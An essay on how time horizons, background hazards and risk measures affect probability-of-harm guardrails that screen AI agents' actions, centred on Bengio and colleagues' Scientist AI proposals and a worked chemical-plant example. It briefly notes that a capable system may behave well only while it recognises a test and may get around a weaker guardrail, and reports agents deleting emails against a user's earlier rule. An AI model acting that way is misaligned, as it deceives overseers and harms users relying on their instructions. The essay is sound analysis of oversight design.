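# Time horizons and discounting in probability-of-harm questions for AI guardrails

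## What a guardrail asks when it estimates the probability of harm

A guardrail checks what an AI system proposes, such as an answer to a user or a command to a machine, and either releases or blocks it. A probability-of-harm guardrail estimates how likely the proposal is to lead to harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a limit.

For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by choosing and taking actions itself, might run a chemical plant and propose to restart a production line that has a worn seal. Before the command reaches the line, software around the agent sends the proposed action and its context (sensor readings, the maintenance log, who is on shift) to a second model, the predictor, with the question "Will a toxic release kill someone?" The predictor returns a probability, say 0.7%. If this is at or above the rejection threshold, which people set in advance, the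 guardrail blocks the command, and the agent must propose something else or hand the matter to a person. Otherwise, the line restarts.

The 0.7% figure depends on how long after the restart a death still counts, which was not stated in the question. The probability is 0.7% over one year and about 2.5% over ten years, with the same plant and the same seal.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that testing an agent thoroughly before using it at the plant does not replace checking each action, because tests are only spot checks. They can reveal problems, but passing them is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe. Real use may differ from the test, attackers are inventive, and a capable system may recognise the test and behave well while it lasts.

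### The Scientist AI proposal

This kind of guardrail is only as reliable as its predictor, and a predictor with its own aims might report a low risk for any action that served them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Scientist AI, a design intended to answer questions about the world without pursuing goals in it. It consists of a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data and weighs them against each other, and an inference machine, which uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training objective depends on a fixed dataset, not on what happens after it answers.

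Bengio and colleagues foresee using their Scientist AI, among other things, as a guardrail for less trustworthy AI. The Scientist AI works out the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the other system's proposal violates at least one of them, and rejects the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. Control might then pass to a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, or that system could find a way around it. In the near term they would adapt existing language models, but they eventually want to train the predictor from scratch, because a model that learns by imitating people may pick up their goals along with their knowledge.

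LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the design. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares the predictor to a scientist who reports the best explanatory theories and has no stake in what follows. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same predictor as part of a wider set of safety checks. An agent's software queries the predictor before a consequential step, such as deploying a software patch.

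LawZero limits its safety argument to hidden goals in the predictor. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or the larger agentic systems that people may build around the predictor. Vague questions are a further problem, even for a perfectly honest predictor, because it can only give the probability of the event described to it.

### Averaging over theories, or heeding the worst plausible one

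In symbols, the guardrail needs

P(H | context, action),

the probability of H given the context and the action. H is the harm event: an outcome that the designers choose and that, in any course of events, either happens or does not.

This expression treats the action as an intervention in the world rather than as evidence about it. If a manager hears that a plant has called in the fire inspectors, she may reasonably suspect a fire hazard, but calling them in does not create one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, mark this difference with the "do" operator of causal modelling, which sets a variable to a value and then follows the effects forward. If the context describes a situation that has probability zero, the mathematics allows any value for the conditional probability, so the 2025 proposal has the guardrail reject such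 queries.

The available data rarely single out one theory of how the world works, and different theories may give very different probabilities of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. The committee could vote, which amounts to averaging the members' probabilities. This works well unless the member with the right theory is in the minority. The committee could instead use the highest probability of harm that any member gives. This is safe, but it lets the member with the most far-fetched theory veto everything. The remedy is to consider how plausible each theory is.

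The *posterior-predictive rule* is the weighted vote. Write x for the context and action together, D for the data and τ for a theory. Then

P(H | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D),

where the sum runs over all theories and P(τ | D), the posterior, is the probability of the theory in the light of the data. The guardrail blocks if the result exceeds the threshold.

The *cautious rule* compares the highest harm probability among the plausible theories with the threshold. It ranks theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the guardrail runs.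 Nobody knows the true theory's prior probability, so choosing α remains a matter of judgement.

Suppose the plant's records fit three theories about the seal. With probability 90% it is scuffed, and a restart has a 0.1% risk of a fatal release. With probability 8% it is cracked, and the risk is 2%. With probability 2% the rubber has perished, and the risk is 12.5%. The weighted average is 0.09% + 0.16% + 0.25% = 0.5%, and half of it comes from the least probable theory. With α = 0.05, the cautious rule keeps the scuff and crack theories and returns the higher of their two risks, 2%. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the perished-rubber theory and returns 12.5%. If the threshold is 1%, a guardrail that uses the average allows the restart, and one that uses the cautious rule blocks it at either value of α.

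The rule is cautious only when α is small enough, though. With α = 0.1, only the scuff remains, and the "cautious" estimate is 0.1%, a fifth of the average. When Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated gambling game, values of α near 1 let almost everything through.

The two rules specify what to do when theories disagree about the probability of H, but not what H is or by when it has to happen.

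### The missing time clause

The *horizon*, T, is the length of time after the action within which harm counts. None of the three papers by Bengio and his colleagues sets a value for it.

The 2024 paper comes closest, in the worked interpretation that it gives of its own symbols. An agent is in a state s and considers an action a, which leads to a next state s′. A fixed specification supplies the probability that any given state is harmful. Leaving aside the reward that the agent receives on the way, the probability of harm under a theory is then

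P(H | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(H | s′),

with the sum over possible next states. Taken literally this is a horizon of one step, and the paper does not say how long a step lasts. If a step at the plant is a minute, a seal that gives way on the following Tuesday does not count. A designer could get round this by classing some states as harmful for what they will bring about later, so that "waste behind a liner that will corrode" is already a harmful state. But then somebody has to decide how much later, and the horizon has moved into the specification of a harmful state, where it is harder to see. In fairness, Bengio and colleagues offer the next-state formula only as a simple case. Their harm probability may be any function of the theory, the context and the data, so the mathematics would accept a horizon of a century as readily as one of a minute.

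The 2025 proposal is broader and less definite. Its predictor would estimate whether an action could plausibly cause harm "either in the short-term or the long-term", which excludes no time horizon.

In the version of *Safety from Honesty* dated July 14, 2026, the designers specify H, a choice that Bengio and colleagues call normative and very difficult. They say that people should make it, but do not discuss it further. The theorems hold for any H. Dates would fit easily into the framework, since the predictor works on statements that are true or false, and the paper's first example is that it rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030.

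Yet the paper's examples of harm events include no dates. One is that the AI system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is that it has caused a concentration of resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. A third is severe harm to N initially healthy users of a mental-health chatbot, which has a parameter for the number of victims but none for the time by which they are harmed. I would not call this an error, since a theorem about any H can leave the details of H open, but a working guardrail has to specify them.

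### Five actions at a chemical plant

Let H be the event that a toxic release at the plant kills at least one person. The *hazard* is the probability that H occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. The *baseline* is what would happen without the action. Here, the agent does nothing new and the hazard is 0.2% a year, or roughly one fatal release in 500 years of operation. Bengio and colleagues use abstention as the baseline, or a conservative default action when the guardrail checks an agent. Their rule measures the added risk in log-odds, with a separate threshold for the deployment as a whole.

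The agent proposes five actions. All the figures are illustrative.

| Action | What the agent does | One-off risk | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Restarts a line with a worn seal | 0.5% in year 1 | 0.2% |
| B | Stores waste behind a liner that may corrode through, with no human choice in between | 5% in year 20 | 0.2% |
| C | Cuts inspections, so that later operators' errors go unnoticed | none | 0.25% for good |
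| D | Orders stationery | none | 0.2% |
| E | Replaces a valve | 0.3% during the work, in year 1 | 0.1% from year 1 on |

A and B both do damage through physical causes alone, nineteen years apart. C never causes a release by itself, but every year it makes other people's mistakes slightly more dangerous. D has no effect on safety, so a sensible guardrail should allow it. E is a difficult case because it makes the first year more dangerous and every later year safer.

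To combine risks, one multiplies survival probabilities, that is, the chances of getting through each of them without a fatal release. The cumulative harm probability over T years is one minus the product:

P(H within T years) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T)(1 − r),

where h₁ to h_T are the yearly hazards and r is the one-off risk, if it falls within the T years. For the worn seal, r is the 0.5% average over the three theories. Over one year Action A comes to 1 − 0.998 × 0.995, or 0.70%, and over ten years to 1 − 0.998¹⁰ × 0.995, or 2.47%. Action E comes to 1 − 0.999 × 0.997 in the first year, which is 0.40%, twice the baseline.

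Now put the question about Action B in three ways:

- If the agent stores the waste behind this liner, will a toxic release from the plant *ever* kill someone?
- If the agent stores the waste behind this liner, will a toxic release from the plant kill someone *within ten years*?
- Will a toxic release from the plant kill someone *as a direct result* of storing the waste behind this liner?

Here, "direct" means that nobody makes a further choice between the action and the death. Suppose that the liner corrodes through in year 20 and the fumes kill a guard. The answer is yes to the "ever" and "direct result" questions, but no to the ten-year question. Suppose instead that the liner holds, but in year 4 a tanker driver opens the wrong valve at the other end of the site and dies. The answer is then yes to the "ever" and ten-year questions, but no to the "direct result" question. The three questions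 are therefore about different events. A yes to either the ten-year or the "direct result" question implies a yes to the "ever" question, so the probability for "ever" must be at least as high as for either of the others. Those two have no fixed order relative to each other.

The three questions have different answers for B. The probability of harm within ten years is 1.98%, all of it background risk, the same as for the stationery. The probability of harm as a direct result of B is 5%, all of it from the liner. The probability of harm ever occurring reaches 8.7% by the end of year 20 and keeps rising for as long as the plant runs.

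The Scientist AI handles ambiguous wording by spreading its probability over the plausible readings, but this doesn't solve the problem of undated questions. If the predictor is given an undated question about the stationery order and gives equal weight to a one-year reading (0.20%) and a ten-year reading (1.98%), it returns 1.09%. That is the probability of neither event, and it depends on weights that no designer chose. At a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would block the order on the undated and ten-year questions but release it on the one-year question, although ordering stationery changes nothing at the plant.

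## How a constant hazard pushes cumulative harm toward certainty

The probability of harm for the stationery order (Action D) is roughly ten times as high over ten years as over one. All of it comes from background hazard, which accumulates over each year the question covers. If the hazard is constant, the probability of harm approaches certainty as the horizon grows, whatever the action.

### From a yearly hazard to a total

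If every year has the same hazard h and there is no one-off risk, the product of the yearly survival probabilities is simply (1 − h)^T. The cumulative harm probability over T years is then

P(H by T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

The years need not be independent, because the hazard is by definition conditional on there having been no earlier release.

If h is above zero, 1 − h is below one, so repeatedly multiplying by it brings the product arbitrarily close to zero. The cumulative probability of harm therefore tends to one for any constant hazard above zero, though it takes longer when the hazard is smaller.

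Releases can also happen at any moment in a year. If one cuts the year into n equal parts, each with a hazard of h/n, the survival probability over T years is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As n grows this approaches exp(−hT), which gives the continuous form

P(H by T) = 1 − exp(−hT).

For small hazards the two forms barely differ. At h = 0.2% they come to 63.25% and 63.21% after 500 years.

| Horizon | Yearly hazards added up | Cumulative harm probability |
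|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.20% |
| 10 years | 2% | 1.98% |
| 50 years | 10% | 9.5% |
| 500 years | 100% | 63% |

Over short horizons, h times T is a close enough estimate of the cumulative probability of harm. Over 500 years, the average number of fatal releases is one, but some possible histories contain two or three and 37% contain none. The probability of at least one release is therefore 63%, whereas h times T gives 100%.

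In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same model to AI agents. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Ord showed that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fits those results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the task length squares the probability of success. Doubling the period likewise squares the plant's survival probability, which falls from 98.0% over ten years to 96.1% over twenty.

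A constant hazard also doesn't depend on how much time has passed without harm. A plant that has run for 300 years without a death has the same 0.2% chance of one next year as a plant that opened yesterday.

### How soon a fixed threshold blocks everything

To find the horizon at which the total reaches a threshold C, set the two equal and solve for T:

1 − (1 − h)^T = C

(1 − h)^T = 1 − C

T = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − h).

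With h = 0.2% and C = 1%, T is 5.02 years, so the guardrail releases the stationery order at a five-year horizon, where the probability is 0.996%, and blocks it at six years or longer. A higher threshold only moves the block to a longer horizon. The plant's cumulative probability of harm reaches 10% after 53 years, 50% after 346 and 99% after about 2,300.

The other actions reach the 1% threshold at different horizons:

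| Action | Shortest horizon at which a 1% threshold blocks it |
|---|---|
| A, restart with a worn seal | 3 years |
| C, fewer inspections | 5 years |
| B, waste behind a corroding liner | 6 years |
| D, stationery | 6 years |
| E, new valve | 8 years |

At a two-year horizon the guardrail releases all five actions, and at eight years or more it blocks all five, including the valve replacement, which halves the plant's yearly hazard. At six years it treats the liner and the stationery alike, because the liner does not fail until year 20. Blocking the stationery order makes no one safer, because the 0.2% hazard continues without it. If the guardrail applied the same test to doing nothing, it would have to block that too.

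The yearly hazard allowed by a threshold on the total probability of harm therefore depends on the time horizon. A 1% threshold allows a yearly hazard of about 1% over one year, but only about 0.02% over fifty years. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues sets a threshold on this total, while the 2026 rule by Bengio and colleagues limits only the increase compared with abstaining.

### Hazards that fall

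A constant hazard is a convenient but often poor assumption, because operators learn, equipment ages, and plants close. If the yearly hazards differ but all stay below one, the survival probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T) tends to zero as T grows if and only if the sum h₁ + h₂ + … grows without limit.

The first half of the proof uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ exp(−x). The probability of surviving through year T is therefore at most exp(−(h₁ + … + h_T)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the second half, if the sum is finite, then from some year on the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The probability of harm in those years is at most that sum, so the plant survives them all with probability above one half. Only finitely many years come before them, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the probability of surviving forever is above zero.

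Suppose that improvements at the plant cut the hazard by a tenth each year, to 0.18%, 0.162% and so on. The hazards add up to 2%, and the cumulative probability of harm never rises above 1.98%, about what a constant hazard reaches in ten years. A guardrail with a 2% threshold could use the probability that a release will *ever* kill someone and still allow the stationery order. With a 1% threshold, it would block the order at horizons of seven years or more, compared with six or more under the constant hazard.

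A falling hazard keeps a fatal release from becoming certain only if it falls fast enough. If the hazard is 0.2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit and a fatal release is eventually certain. But the cumulative probability takes 85 years to reach 1% and about 10^150 years to reach 50%, so the certainty has no practical importance.

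The cumulative probability of harm never reaches its limit if a plant has a finite life. If this plant is certain to close after 40 years and leaves nothing dangerous behind, a constant 0.2% hazard gives a 7.7% probability that a release ever kills someone, which is still far above a 1% threshold.

### Hazards that nobody knows exactly

Uncertainty about a constant hazard affects cumulative harm much as a falling hazard does. Suppose an engineer thinks a plant's design is equally likely to be sound, with a hazard of zero, or flawed, with a hazard of 1% a year. The cumulative probability of harm over T years is then ½ × (1 − 0.99^T), which stays below 0.5 however long the horizon. If she knew the hazard was 0.5% a year, the average of the two, the cumulative probability would approach one as the horizon grew.

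| Horizon | Harm probability, half on 0 and half on 1% | Harm probability, hazard known to be 0.5% | Average hazard in the next year, if no release so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 10 years | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.47% |
| 50 years | 19.7% | 22.2% | 0.38% |
| 100 years | 31.7% | 39.4% | 0.27% |
| 500 years | 49.7% | 91.8% | 0.007% |

The last column falls, although no plant has become safer, because each year without a release is a little more evidence that the design is sound. After T such years, the probability of a flaw has dropped from one half to 0.99^T / (1 + 0.99^T), and the average hazard has dropped with it.

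A predictor must therefore compound the hazard within each theory before averaging across theories. If it averages first, it gives a 92% probability of harm at 500 years instead of the correct 50%. The cautious rule takes the highest harm probability among the plausible theories. If both theories count as plausible, it gives 99% at 500 years, but in the first year it exceeds the average by only half a percentage point.

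The ceiling of 0.5 comes from the belief that the hazard may be exactly zero. If the engineer spreads her belief evenly over all hazards between zero and 1%, the probability again approaches one, but more slowly than with a known hazard of 0.5%. After 500 years it is about 80%.

This makes trends in pooled data hard to interpret. Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of those times is 0.25, but it would be 0.32 under a constant hazard. In 2025 Ord considered the gap small enough to be noise. He also warned in a footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the pooled hazard will seem to fall even if the hazard within each task is constant. In February 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves, he concluded that agents' hazards probably do decline as a task goes on.

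Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Unless a curve of the kind METR fits is very steep, it can come from a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards or from a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise during the task. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a task as to succeed once on a similar task of twice the length. If the hazard falls during the task, a single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long.

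In METR's public data, Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above a factor of two, and so no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the intervals from runs in different batches lay wholly below two, which points to a rising hazard. I put less weight on the second finding because it disappears in the newer release when only tasks with measured human times are included. It also depends on treating a long task as a short one carried on for longer, an assumption that cannot be tested with these data.

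If accident records from many plants show fatal releases becoming rarer with age, the reason may be that the worst plants had their accidents early and closed. A guardrail designer who concluded from these records that plants become safer with age would underestimate the hazard at an old plant with a known flaw.

### Opportunities to do harm, not turns of dialogue

For an AI agent, years or minutes may be the wrong unit. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, study agents that lose track of a safety rule during a long conversation, with no attacker involved. A user might tell an agent to clean out an inbox but to ask before deleting anything. Many messages later, the user asks it to carry on but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent deletes emails without asking.

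They tested seven models on 103 scenarios of this kind, five times each. In one version of the long conversation, the user repeated the rule when resuming the task. In the other, the rule appeared only in the earlier history. GPT-5.5 completed the task safely in the first version but broke the rule in the second in 11.5% of these pairs. Across all seven models, this rate ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

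Shen and colleagues also prove a proposition about such agents' safety-critical opportunities, the points at which an agent could break the rule. Let h_k be the probability that the agent breaks the rule at opportunity k, given everything that has happened before and no violation so far. If h_k is at least ε_k after every possible safe history, and ε₁ + ε₂ + … grows without limit, then the agent eventually breaks the rule with probability one.

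The proof multiplies the factors 1 − ε_k and applies the inequality 1 − x ≤ exp(−x), as above. The agent's outputs and tasks need not be independent, since each hazard already takes the whole history into account. If every hazard is at least some fixed ε, the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This is the formula for the plant, with opportunities in place of years and a lower bound in place of an exact value.

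The number n counts the occasions on which the harm could happen, not turns of dialogue. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it, then exchanges 84 messages with it on unrelated topics such as Bauhaus architecture before returning to the task. The agent can break the backup rule only when it deletes the file, so the 84 messages matter only if they make a mistake more likely at that point. Similarly, if the plant's 0.2% hazard comes entirely from twenty tanker deliveries a year, each delivery has a hazard of about 0.01%. A year without deliveries adds nothing to the total, and a year with forty adds twice the usual amount.

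The proposition gives a sufficient condition for eventual failure, but Shen and colleagues do not claim that every agent must fail. In their counterexample, the hazard is one half at the first opportunity and halves at each later one. It never reaches zero, yet the agent has a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. An agent might also reach a state from which no violation is possible, after which the hazard is zero.

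The measured rate of 11.5% also can't be used as ε, because it is an average over scenarios. An agent that always forgets certain rules and never forgets the others could produce the same average, and for the rules it never forgets, ten opportunities would be no riskier than one. If the hazard were instead at least 11.5% after every safe history, the probability of a violation over ten opportunities would be at least about 70%.

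A clean test record does not rule out a constant hazard either. Shen and colleagues propose a defence that restates the relevant rules to the agent and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. With this defence, GPT-5.5 produced no such failures in 515 pairs of runs. Even if the pairs were independent, a hazard of 0.5% would produce a clean record about 8% of the time. Over 500 opportunities in real use, the same hazard would give a 92% chance of at least one violation. The pairs repeat the same 103 scenarios, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 515 independent pairs would be.

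### The time of perils

With the largest harms, nobody can pool data, and philosophers disagree about whether the hazard will fall. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and that the resulting risk is unsustainable. He puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every century carried that risk, humanity would have about a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries.

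Ord thinks the hazard can fall. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the arithmetic from Ord's book. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 90.5%.

He gives two main reasons why such a fall may be easier than it sounds. Some work done now, such as building institutions to manage these risks, lowers the hazard in many later centuries, so constant effort could produce a falling risk. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new ones would eventually stop arriving. He adds that the risk need not fall forever if it becomes low enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

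The *time of perils hypothesis*, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the view that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad examines it in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value and the same risk. At 20% risk per century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds just a tenth of a century's value, because the people it saves face the same 20% risk in every later century.

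The value of reducing risk changes if the danger is temporary, a "time of perils". If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the same cut is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth only 0.4 centuries if the danger lasts twenty. The benefit is therefore enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments do not establish either condition.

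Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Greater international unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's survival and not only their own citizens'. But several countries contain at least 5% of the world's population, so for them unity would multiply the stakes by at most twenty, much less than the argument requires.

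The economic argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, is that richer societies spend more on safety because further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he has two objections. First, the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas those who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangerous technology, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to deflect them towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

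Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an engineered pandemic or a hostile artificial intelligence. Even his critic Rendall (2024) accepts in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that dealing with one risk or another will not solve the problem.

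I think Thorstad shows that the arguments for a steep fall in the hazard are incomplete, but not that the hazard will stay constant. He himself calls these arguments inconclusive, and he leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. His strongest point is that if new technology is the reason to think the risk is high today, more powerful technology is a reason to expect the risk to rise later. Ord's point about a limited stock of dangerous discoveries would answer this if true, but nobody knows how large the stock is.

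If a guardrail's question is whether an existential catastrophe will *ever* follow an action, the answer depends on how this dispute is resolved. For the stationery order, the probability is 100% under a constant risk of 1% per century and 9.5% under Ord's falling series. No information about the stationery would help determine which figure is right.

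## Measuring only the risk that an action adds

With a 1% threshold and a six-year horizon, the guardrail blocks the stationery order because the estimated probability of H covers everything that could go wrong at the plant, whether or not the order contributes to it. The natural fix is to compare the action with a baseline. The predictor estimates the probability of H with and without the action, and the guardrail blocks the action only if it raises that probability by enough. The two probabilities are equal for the stationery order at every horizon, so the guardrail always allows it.

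The 2024 rule by Bengio and colleagues does not subtract a baseline for the risk that exists without the action. This could work well in their simulated gambling game. With the guardrail that averages over theories, no agent died when the threshold was low, though agents died often when it was higher. But background risk has no time to build up over a horizon of one step.

### Three ways to compare two probabilities

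Write p₀ for the cumulative harm probability under the baseline and p₁ for the same probability with the action. There are three common ways to compare them:

- the difference, p₁ − p₀, which is the *excess risk*
- the risk ratio, p₁ / p₀
- the rise in log-odds, logit(p₁) − logit(p₀), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The odds of an event, p / (1 − p), are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Medical researchers often report the *odds ratio*, which is the odds with a treatment divided by the odds without it. The rise in log-odds is the logarithm of this ratio.

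For the restart with a worn seal (Action A), p₀ over one year is 0.20% and p₁ is 0.70%. The difference is 0.50 percentage points, the ratio is 3.5, and the rise in log-odds is 1.26.

The difference is the easiest measure to interpret. If a thousand such plants restarted a line with such a seal, about five more of them would have a fatal release that year. But the difference works badly for rare catastrophes. A threshold of 0.1 percentage points would allow an action that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in two thousand.

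The ratio would flag that action, but it doesn't show how much risk the action adds. *What’s the Risk*, a guide to these measures, points out that the risk ratio is 2 both when a risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and when it rises from 45% to 90%. The ratio also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed one. If the baseline risk is 50%, no action can more than double it.

The log-odds have no such ceiling. A rise from 98% to 99% counts exactly as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, because each multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.02. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when harm is rare, but the two diverge as the risk grows, and *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* gives 10% as a rough upper limit for treating them as similar. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined 193 medical trials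 with a yes-or-no main outcome. Of the 24 that reported an odds ratio, five had one that differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%. The plant's background risk passes 10% after 53 years, so a designer who reads a rise in log-odds as a relative increase in risk will misread it at longer horizons.

### The log-odds rule

In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues choose the log-odds. Suppose the software around the predictor has an answer q ready to release. The predictor estimates the probability of H if the software releases q, and again if it abstains and returns a "no prediction" marker instead. In both cases, the rule for handling every other query stays the same. The rise is

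Δ = logit P(H | c, release q) − logit P(H | c, abstain),

where c is the context of the deployment, which may include past queries. The guardrail withholds q if Δ is at least α.

This α limits added risk and is unrelated to the α that selects plausible theories in the 2024 paper. Bengio and colleagues give it no value, but say that designers should choose it conservatively to allow for errors in the predictor's estimates. In practice it has to be above zero, because at α = 0 the guardrail would block even the stationery order, whose rise is exactly zero. An α of 0.1 blocks any action that raises the odds of harm by about 10.5% or more, and an α of 0.69 blocks any action that at least doubles them.

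The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the rule first clips every probability to the range [ε, 1 − ε], where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 0.5. If ε is 0.001, the rule treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% and any probability above 99.9% as 99.9%.

Clipping can hide risks. Over a week, the plant's baseline probability of harm is about 0.004%. An action that raised it to 0.09% would make a fatal release more than twenty times as likely, but the rule would treat both figures as 0.1%, so the measured increase would be zero. A designer who shortens the horizon therefore also has to lower ε.

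Bengio and colleagues remark that "no separate assumption on the absolute background-harm probability is required", because the rule counts only what a release adds. This is true of their theorem, and it is true of harmless actions, which show no rise at any level of background risk. But the rise that a harmful action shows depends heavily on the background. Suppose three plants restart a line with the same worn seal, which adds the same one-off risk of 0.5%:

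| Background risk over the year | Excess risk from the seal | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.50 points | 3.26 |
| 0.2% | 0.50 points | 1.26 |
| 2% | 0.49 points | 0.22 |

With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks the restart at the two safer plants and allows it at the most dangerous one, even though the seal is about equally likely to cause an additional fatal accident at all three. Choosing a sensible α requires some idea of the background risk.

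The problem is smaller for some of the harms that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, such as the AI system itself taking actions that reduce human oversight. A system that always abstains can hardly have done this, so the baseline probability is close to zero. Clipping replaces it with ε, which turns the comparison into an absolute limit on p₁ of about 0.16% when ε = 0.001 and α = 0.5. The baseline does matter for outcomes that also have other causes, such as a death at a chemical plant or severe harm to a chatbot's users.

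### How each measure changes with the horizon

Background risk accumulates over time, so lengthening the horizon has much the same effect as moving to a more dangerous plant. The figures that follow come from the plant's assumed hazards, not from any of the papers.

The survival probability over T years is 0.998^T under the baseline and 0.995 × 0.998^T with the worn seal, so the excess risk of Action A is

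p₁ − p₀ = 0.998^T − 0.995 × 0.998^T = 0.005 × 0.998^T.

The excess includes the factor 0.998^T because the seal changes the answer only if nothing else would have killed someone within the T years. The excess is 0.50 points at one year and 0.45 points at fifty. It falls below 0.1 points after 804 years, when 0.998^T drops below 0.2.

Every other action's excess risk also tends to zero as the horizon grows, if the baseline hazard is constant. Excess risk equals the baseline survival probability minus the survival probability with the action, so it can't exceed the baseline survival probability, which itself tends to zero. If the agent proposed to open every valve in the plant and kill someone for certain tomorrow, the excess risk would be 99.8 points over one year and 37 points over 500 years, but less than 0.1 points over 3,451 years. The sabotage is equally deadly in each case, but over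 3,451 years someone would almost certainly die in a release anyway, and the probability of a death within the horizon doesn't depend on how early it happens.

The risk ratio tends to one for the same reason, since it cannot exceed 1 / p₀. The log-odds are more complicated. Writing S₀ and S₁ for the survival probabilities 1 − p₀ and 1 − p₁, one can split the rise into two parts:

Δ = ln(p₁ / p₀) + ln(S₀ / S₁).

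As T grows, p₁ and p₀ both approach one and ln(p₁ / p₀) goes to zero. This leaves ln(S₀ / S₁), which measures the total hazard the action has added by year T. For the worn seal, this term is −ln 0.995, or 0.005, at every horizon. For the corroding liner (Action B), it is 0.051 from year 20 on. Cutting inspections (Action C) adds hazard every year, so the term is 0.0005 × T and grows without bound.

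| Horizon | A: excess risk | A: ratio | A: log-odds rise | C: excess risk | C: ratio | C: log-odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.50 points | 3.5 | 1.26 | 0.05 points | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 years | 0.49 points | 1.25 | 0.23 | 0.49 points | 1.25 | 0.23 |
| 50 years | 0.45 points | 1.05 | 0.05 | 2.2 points | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 500 years | 0.18 points | 1.003 | 0.008 | 8.1 points | 1.13 | 0.37 |
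| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | none |

Over ten years the two actions are equally bad on every measure, because 0.5% at once and 0.05% a year for ten years add up to the same total. The seal looks much worse than the missing inspections over one year and much better over fifty.

The three measures can also lead to different decisions. With α = 0.1, the log-odds rule blocks the restart at horizons of up to 24 years and allows it at 25, while a 0.1-point limit on excess risk still blocks it at horizons of up to eight centuries. The log-odds rule blocks the cut in inspections even at a one-year horizon, while the 0.1-point limit allows it at one and two years and blocks it from three years on.

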